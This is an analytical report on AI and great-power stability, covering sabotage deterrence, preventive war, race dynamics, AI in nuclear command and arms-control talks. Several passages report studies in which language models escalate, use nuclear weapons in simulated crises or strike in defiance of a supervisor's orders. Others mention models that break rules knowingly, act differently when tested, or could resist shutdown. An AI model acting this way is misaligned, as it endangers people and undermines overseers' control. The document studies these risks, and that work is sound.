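Many alarms would be false even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any given year that a rival is close to a dangerous breakthrough. Suppose also that a spy agency detects 90% of these cases but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Only about 27% of its alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that wasn't close to a breakthrough.

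Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They want governments to reduce it by letting each other verify where chips are and inspect data centres, possibly using AI. They are right that frightened governments might attack even without MAIM, but a government that has already prepared its cyberattacks and announced that it will use them can act on a false alarm much faster.

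### Deciding when to act

A threat of sabotage works best if the rival knows what would provoke it. The main red line that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest is "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation with no human help. Delaney notes that a country could approach this line so gradually that no single step seemed worth a crisis. This is now a practical problem, because METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI helping with the research. People are still involved, and it is unclear how small their share would have to be to cross the line.

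Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This argument is more convincing for attacks, which governments know they are making, than for AI research, where a company might cross a red line while its government believed it was only improving a commercial product.

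David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the concern that recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would take months or years, and suggest setting an earlier red line if it could happen faster.

### Delay and escalation

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that the threat of sabotage may not deter a determined state, because stopping voluntarily is almost as bad for it as being sabotaged. It loses the project either way. Suppose a project costs 1, success is worth 20, and sabotage would stop it 80% of the time. The state can expect to gain 3 by trying and nothing by giving up, so it should try. To deter it, sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time or do harm beyond stopping the project.

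Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage would be useful even if the rival continued its project, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. The value of a delay depends on which state causes it. China is about seven months behind, so delaying American projects by six months could almost close the gap if Chinese work continued. The same delay would do little for Russia, which has a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

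The objection about escalation is harder to answer. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the RAND group's argument that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A smaller conventional attack might kill people in a nuclear-armed state and still leave it enough computing power to continue developing AI. Each government would also watch the other's AI companies closely but with little certainty, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first, whereas peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by doing so.

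In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that a government at war may consider data centres worth bombing. But the war had already begun, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are not evidence that a government would start a nuclear crisis over a data centre.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM would be as reliable as nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison unfair because MAIM needs to hold for only a few years, until governments can agree on verification. But a few years is a long time for two nuclear powers to threaten each other's most valuable industry. Covert sabotage seems much more plausible than bombing, but it is also the part of MAIM least likely to stop a large and determined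 project.

### When preventive attack is most likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework for assessing the risk of preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

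The newsletter Import AI gives the study's four variables:

- how large, fast and lasting the expected shift in power is
- whether an attack would stop it
- what the attack would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

A state that is falling behind is most likely to attack first when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect whoever gets AGI first to keep those gains.

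The finding about monopolies is surprising because most writing on preventive war over AI is about the follower. The two-period example suggests a reason for the finding. A follower with only an even chance of winning today has nothing to gain by attacking if its rival offers enough now. A leader with AGI might have a 90% chance of winning today but expect only a 50% chance once the follower catches up. With losses from war of 0.05 per period, it would get 1.7 by fighting and at most 1.55 by keeping the peace. The leader's AI might also reduce those losses. However, the United States faced a similar choice during its nuclear monopoly and did not attack the Soviet Union.

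Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a follower would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself very rapidly.

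Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so he thinks leaders will never face a single last chance to act. He wrote in early 2026 that neither American nor Chinese officials seemed to fear an approaching strategic defeat. If progress stays gradual, his argument is a strong reason to expect peace. It would no longer be one if a laboratory made a sudden breakthrough, or if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish during such a war.

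### Promising restraint

The leading state could try to remove its rival's reason for attacking by showing that it would not use its advantage to threaten the rival's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. A promise of restraint would be hard to believe. The gains from breaking it could be enormous, so an aggressive government might make the promise, wait until it was dominant, and then break it. Even a sincere government might change its mind, or lose an election to someone who never wanted to make the promise.

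Governments usually make promises credible by giving themselves something to lose if they break them. A president who publicly promises not to attack, for example, may lose votes or allies by attacking. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited, and other countries could do little to punish a state that dominated them all.

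The leading state could more easily convince its rival that it would show restraint if the rival was unsure how much danger it faced. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can give any state the power to destroy their government, a 50% chance that the United States would get that power if so, and a 50% chance that it would then use it. They would put the overall danger at 12.5%. If American promises halved only the last of these chances, the danger would fall to about 6%, which might be low enough to make war seem the greater risk. The promises might not have to last forever, because China could expect to catch up.

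### Guarantees, caps and shared AI

Some measures would remove the option of attacking instead of attaching penalties to it. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees. They discuss using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave. Delaney describes a stronger version, in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and also block attempts to build a new AI without this rule.

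The follower would have to be able to check such guarantees. It would gain little from a restriction built into chips if the leader could secretly make others without it, or from a rule inside a model if the leader could retrain the model. Inspectors would need access to chip factories and data centres that both countries treat as secret. The leader would also worry that an inspector could steal its designs, or that an enemy could use a mechanism for shutting down its AI during a war.

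Governments could also avoid a large gap by sharing advanced AI, developing it together, or agreeing on a maximum level of capability. This would raise p2 in the two-period example, and, as the small-shift case shows, even a war with small losses would then not be worthwhile. But a cap requires both sides to be able to detect cheating. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which counting chips would not reveal.

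The leading state might refuse any of these measures. It may believe that the world would be safer if it were dominant, or expect its rival to use the delay to catch up and then leave the agreement. Its politicians may also see concessions under threat as weakness. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States by making a terrible war less likely. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war with the Soviet Union.

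Mazarr suggests that both governments commit not to attack each other's AI projects and protect their own well enough for an attack to seem pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for making the American AI industry more resilient. Protecting AI projects in this way conflicts with MAIM, in which stability requires data centres to stay vulnerable. If a rival hid and fortified its AI projects and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as a sign that it was preparing to dominate others. Fortification could also be dangerous while it was under way, because a state that was falling behind might sabotage a rival's project early if it thought it was about to lose the chance.

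### A race that nobody wins

The arguments so far assume that the country that builds superintelligence will control it. Rendall and colleagues think a race carries three risks: a country could lose, the race could start a war, or the AI could pursue goals its developers did not intend and nobody could stop it. They consider the third risk the worst and think the assumption of control hides it. If nobody could control the AI, no state would gain the power it had raced for.

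Racing makes countries more likely to build dangerous AI systems because building AI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely. Each country has less time for safety research, keeps more of its work secret, and has a reason to skip tests if it thinks its rival is skipping them. The least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If five projects each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will do so.

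How likely AI is to escape human control is disputed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that AI would seek power by 2043. Such surveys record opinions about something nobody has yet seen. Some of the weaknesses behind the concern are better supported by evidence. Current systems sometimes knowingly break rules and behave differently when they detect a test.

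RAND has modelled the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A simple example shows how loss of control could change this. Suppose a country gains 10 if it alone builds superintelligence and 0 if only its rival does. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if both slow down, each gets 6. In the last column, the chance of losing control is 20% if one country races and 30% if both do, and each country loses 20 if that happens.

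| One country's choice | Its rival's choice | Its gain if AI stays under control | Its gain with a risk of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Slow down | 6 | 6 |
| Race | Slow down | 10 | 4 |
| Slow down | Race | 0 | −4 |
| Race | Race | 5 | −2.5 |

Without the risk, a country always does better by racing, but with it, the country should slow down if it expects its rival to slow down and race if it expects the rival to race. Being able to check what the rival is doing therefore becomes much more valuable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding risks such as misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. In the example, leaders would race anyway if they thought racing alone carried less than about a 13% risk, so their beliefs about safety matter as much as their trust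 in each other.

Aschenbrenner used the same danger to argue for racing. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety, then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would use its lead for safety. They suggest that countries share what they learn about keeping AI under control, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

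Losing control of an AI would also create a new commitment problem. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to conflict between people and AGI, and argues that commitment problems and failures of information are especially likely in such a conflict. An AI that was growing stronger could not easily convince people that it would leave them alone later, and people could not easily convince it that they would never shut it down.

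### Signs that a state is preparing to act

Plans alone would reveal little about whether a state would attack, because armed forces plan for many wars that they never fight. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the American think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, considering measures that range from diplomacy to strikes on data centres. This shows that people close to the American government take intervention seriously, but not that the government has decided on it. Chinese officials who read the report may still find American promises of restraint harder to believe.

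| Sign | Innocent or routine explanation | What would make it stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers enter a rival's data centres | Ordinary espionage | They hide destructive code in the power or cooling controls, where there is little to steal |
| Leaders warn about a rival's AI | Domestic politics or bargaining | They name a red line privately as well, and minor sabotage follows when the rival crosses it |
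| A state disperses and fortifies its own data centres | Protection against crime or an unrelated war | It does so suddenly, with air defences, soon after learning of a rival's breakthrough |
| Missile trucks and submarines leave their bases | A military exercise | There is no exercise or other crisis, and the leaders move to bunkers |

The third sign could also mean that a state was planning its own bid for AI dominance, so a rival might mistake one plan for the other. Several signs at once would be much more worrying than any one alone, especially if the state also called its engineers home and stockpiled foreign chips.

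A government planning an open attack on a nuclear power would probably want to know how other countries would react. It might ask them, as Soviet officials did in 1969 about a strike on China. If a government asked how others would react to a strike on a rival's data centres, that would be strong evidence that it was planning one. However, a government that only wanted to frighten its rival could ask the same questions and make sure the rival heard.

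## AI in nuclear crises and the agreements meant to limit the risk

A nuclear war could also begin without either side planning it or expecting to disarm the other. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) distinguishes three kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a line, accidental when a malfunction or other unplanned event causes it, and inadvertent when a government does something on purpose without realising how threatening its rival will find it. AI could contribute to all three, but Zatsepina worries most about inadvertent escalation, which can happen even when every machine works as designed.

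### Less time to decide

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are all adding AI to their command systems. The Pentagon hopes that processing more information sooner will give it a "decision advantage". Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, but their rivals would be speeding up too.

Suppose a missile fired from a nearby submarine will land in ten minutes. The warning network needs four minutes to confirm the launch, and an order to retaliate needs three to reach the crews, so leaders have three minutes to decide. If AI confirms the launch in one minute, they have six. But if the attacker uses AI to blind the warning satellites for the first five minutes, leaders have only one minute, even if their own AI confirms the launch a minute after the satellites recover. Leaders who expect this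 may decide in advance what to do, or let commanders fire without further orders. Chinese researchers' fear of 90-second American decisions could push China toward such measures even if the figure is wrong.

### False and planted data

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Sunlight on clouds had set off its satellites' sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Governments have probably kept other near misses secret. Zatsepina points out that an AI system trained on past crises would therefore learn from an incomplete record, and its users might not know what was missing.

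AI could also weaken the rule that two independent kinds of sensor must detect an attack. Suppose satellites and radars each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will raise one on the same day about once every 2,700 years. But suppose one AI system interprets both sets of data and has a flaw that makes it mistakenly detect an attack in both on one day in 10,000. False alarms from both would then coincide about once every 27 years. An enemy that discovered the flaw could trigger it deliberately, as could a third country that wanted the two enemies to fight.

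### Trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. Petrov knew that his warning system was new and had faults. An officer whose system had been right a thousand times would find it much harder to overrule. That trust would be justified in ordinary cases, but a good record on other tasks is weak evidence that the system would correctly identify a nuclear attack.

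Kimball adds that commanders under pressure may get a list of responses generated by an algorithm. If the list includes four kinds of strike but no phone call to the other side's leader, the commander still makes the choice, but from a list that omits what may be the best option.

### Conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces

Some missiles, radars and command networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If the United States used AI to find 30 launchers for China's DF-26 missile and destroyed them with conventional weapons, about ten of the launchers it hit might have a nuclear role. Chinese leaders might see the attack as the start of a disarming strike, even if American commanders saw it as a way to protect their ships.

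*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces with the help of AI includes nuclear command and control. An enemy attacking the network to win a conventional battle could accidentally cut off some nuclear forces. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, and says that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

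### Automated forces reacting to each other

Automated forces could escalate a clash before anyone understood it. If two fleets of armed drones each answered an attack with 20% more force than they received, the attacks would be about six times as strong after ten responses. If people took six hours to approve each response, this escalation would take two and a half days, giving the two governments time to talk. It would take less than a minute if software responded every five seconds. Share prices fell in a similar way in the American "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other's sales. Exchanges now halt trading automatically after large falls, but no such mechanism exists between hostile armed forces.

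The danger is greater if the two sides' systems interpret events differently. In Russian military thinking, "strategic deterrence" continues during a war and combines military and non-military pressure. A Western system built to assume that deterrence comes before a war could mistake a limited Russian attack meant as a warning for the start of a much larger one. This is a conceptual argument by Zatsepina, who makes no claim about how Russia actually uses AI.

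### How AI could make a crisis safer

A better warning system would have recognised the sunlight on the clouds in 1983. AI might also help leaders understand a rival's motives and let them practise for a crisis in realistic simulations. Some Chinese experts share this optimism. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report arguing that when countries distrust each other, better reconnaissance gives their leaders more credible information. A researcher at Dalian Maritime University suggested in 2022 that AI could strengthen arms agreements by making it more efficient to check arsenals.

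Zatsepina doubts that AI will stabilise deterrence, because that would require transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust. This is a strong objection to shared monitoring but a weaker one to better warning, since a country can reduce its own false alarms without trusting anyone. A more serious difficulty is that a system that counts a rival's missile trucks to check a treaty also helps to target them.

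### Language models in simulated conflicts

Governments are interested in using language models as military advisers, so researchers have tested how the models behave in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight AI agents each lead an invented country for 14 turns of one simulated day. On every turn, the agents wrote private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. Each game began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All eight agents in a game ran on the same model, and nobody told them it was a simulation.

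All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Most did so even when the game began in peace. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But as Fujimoto and Benz point out, they chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones. One of the five models had no safety training, and all date from 2023.

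Later models have differed in how readily they escalate. In tests described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

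### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had 347 warheads and a larger army.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more extreme. Only the model that made the move learned that this was an accident.

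The models played 21 games. In 95% of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for cities. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two. The last two columns leave out games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
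|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18% of those that involved at least tactical use.

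GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of its six open-ended games, but in all eight with a deadline. All six of its wins came in games with deadlines, which would have only about a 3% chance of happening if deadlines made no difference. However, those games also involved different crises, which may explain part of the change. A military that tested a model only in open-ended exercises could still be badly misled about how the model would behave in a real crisis.

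The high rate of nuclear use is less informative, because the rules rewarded it. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but a model could still win after a nuclear exchange that no real government would call a victory.

### What a simulated leader can show

In a fairer test, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China in 2024. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and unable to account properly for differences between opponents. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes a more cautious finding, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The 2024 study tested models that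 are now old. Experts in a game also do not have to live with the results, so their choices are an imperfect guide to what a president would do.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes an attempt to make the simulations more realistic. Keay supplied an AI model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games, then ran scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. In the simulations, countries usually used nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war, well before their survival was at risk. The attacks were mostly limited, and the wars tended to end in stalemate or bargaining. Keay found the same pattern in exercises with human players, but the two results are not independent because the model was given lessons from human war games.

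Simulations are most useful for testing AI advisers. Researchers can use them to find out whether a model becomes reckless near a deadline or never suggests a concession, and can easily repeat them with each new model. Simulations cannot measure how likely human leaders are to use nuclear weapons. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers the possibility that human restraint is weaker than it looks, since the world has had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years.

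### What Biden and Xi agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and included no definitions or inspections. Saalman notes that China's arms control white paper of November 2025 returned to an older, vaguer phrase, human control over "relevant weapon systems". This makes the 2024 commitment less clear, though it may not mean that China has changed its position.

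American policy since 2022 has been broader, at least on paper. The United States has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. For conventional weapons it requires only human "judgement", and it is unclear which standard would apply to a system used for both nuclear and conventional weapons.

Kimball wrote in September 2026 that nuclear-armed states had still not held sustained talks on how each would apply the principle. Some unofficial contact continues. NTI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, has begun a two-year project with a Shanghai research institute to develop joint recommendations.

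### What human control rules out

| Use of AI | Does a human still decide on nuclear use? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Software launches missiles when sensors report an attack | No | A false alarm starts a war |
| A "dead hand" launches unless someone keeps cancelling the order | No, unless not cancelling counts as a decision | A broken link looks like a dead government |
| AI reports an attack and the president has a few minutes to respond | Yes | The president trusts a false report |
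| AI ranks the options and a leader chooses one | Yes | The list leaves out the safest option |
| AI-guided conventional weapons destroy nuclear launchers | Yes, but only after the attack | The victim thinks a disarming strike has begun |

The principle clearly forbids only the first arrangement in the table. That prohibition is still useful because states can have military reasons to automate. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which found that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, since the government has less chance to change its mind. But most of the dangers described above can arise even when a human makes the final decision.

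### The end of New START and the Shenzhen meeting

New START let American and Russian inspectors make up to 18 visits a year to each other's bases, and required both countries to exchange data on their forces. These measures let each government check its fears about the other's arsenal, although the treaty did not regulate AI. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so much of this openness had ended before the treaty expired in February 2026. That month an American delegation was due to meet Russian and Chinese officials in Geneva, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Delegation Holds Back-to-Back Talks with Russia and China* (2026), although China had refused to join reduction talks.

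Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. One of the four points in their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concerns nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

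The declaration does not mention AI. It also sets no date for the dialogue and commits nobody to reducing an arsenal, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. Such a crisis channel could be more useful than the declaration, because a government that suspected a false alarm could ask the other side about it. It would help only if leaders answered in time and believed each other.

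### Why China resists limits

China says the United States and Russia should make large cuts before asking it to accept limits. In August 2025, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called trilateral disarmament talks "unreasonable and unrealistic" because Chinese and American forces were not at the same level, according to the Washington Examiner's *China dismisses Trump hopes of trilateral denuclearization talks with Russia*. A freeze would preserve an American stockpile about six times as large as China's. If both countries cut their stockpiles in half, the ratio would stay the same and China would have fewer weapons to hide.

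Openness is also riskier for countries with smaller arsenals. New START required the United States and Russia to declare how many missiles and launchers they had at each base. China relies partly on keeping such information secret, and AI that can combine declarations with satellite images would make the information more useful to an attacker.

If the United States, Russia and China each accepted New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, American planners would face a combined 3,100 Russian and Chinese warheads. They might want as many as Russia and China together, but Russia could then demand as many as the United States and China together. The two demands can't both be met if China has any deployed warheads. An agreement would be easier if governments cared less about matching their rivals and more about keeping enough weapons to retaliate.

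### What inspectors could check

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed equipment to tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but this does not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. A government could also change the software after the inspectors left.

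Kimball proposes several measures that do not require full verification. Governments could build automated "firebreaks" into command systems to block AI actions that lead towards nuclear use, report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and accept independent audits. These measures would be most useful for preventing accidents that governments already want to avoid, but would do little to stop a government determined to cheat.

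Limits on how quickly missiles can fire would be easier to check than limits on software. If a country stores its warheads several hours' drive from its missiles, a faulty program can't start a nuclear strike within minutes, and inspectors or satellites may be able to see the warheads being moved. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to stop planning for prompt retaliation, but China has been moving towards launch on warning.

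### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement on AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham hopes the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and the United States, will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027.

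The proposal does not mention nuclear weapons. It could still reduce some of the risk if armed forces used models that outside experts had tested, but a state could exempt its military systems. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Trump has dismissed international guardrails. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wrote in September that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president.
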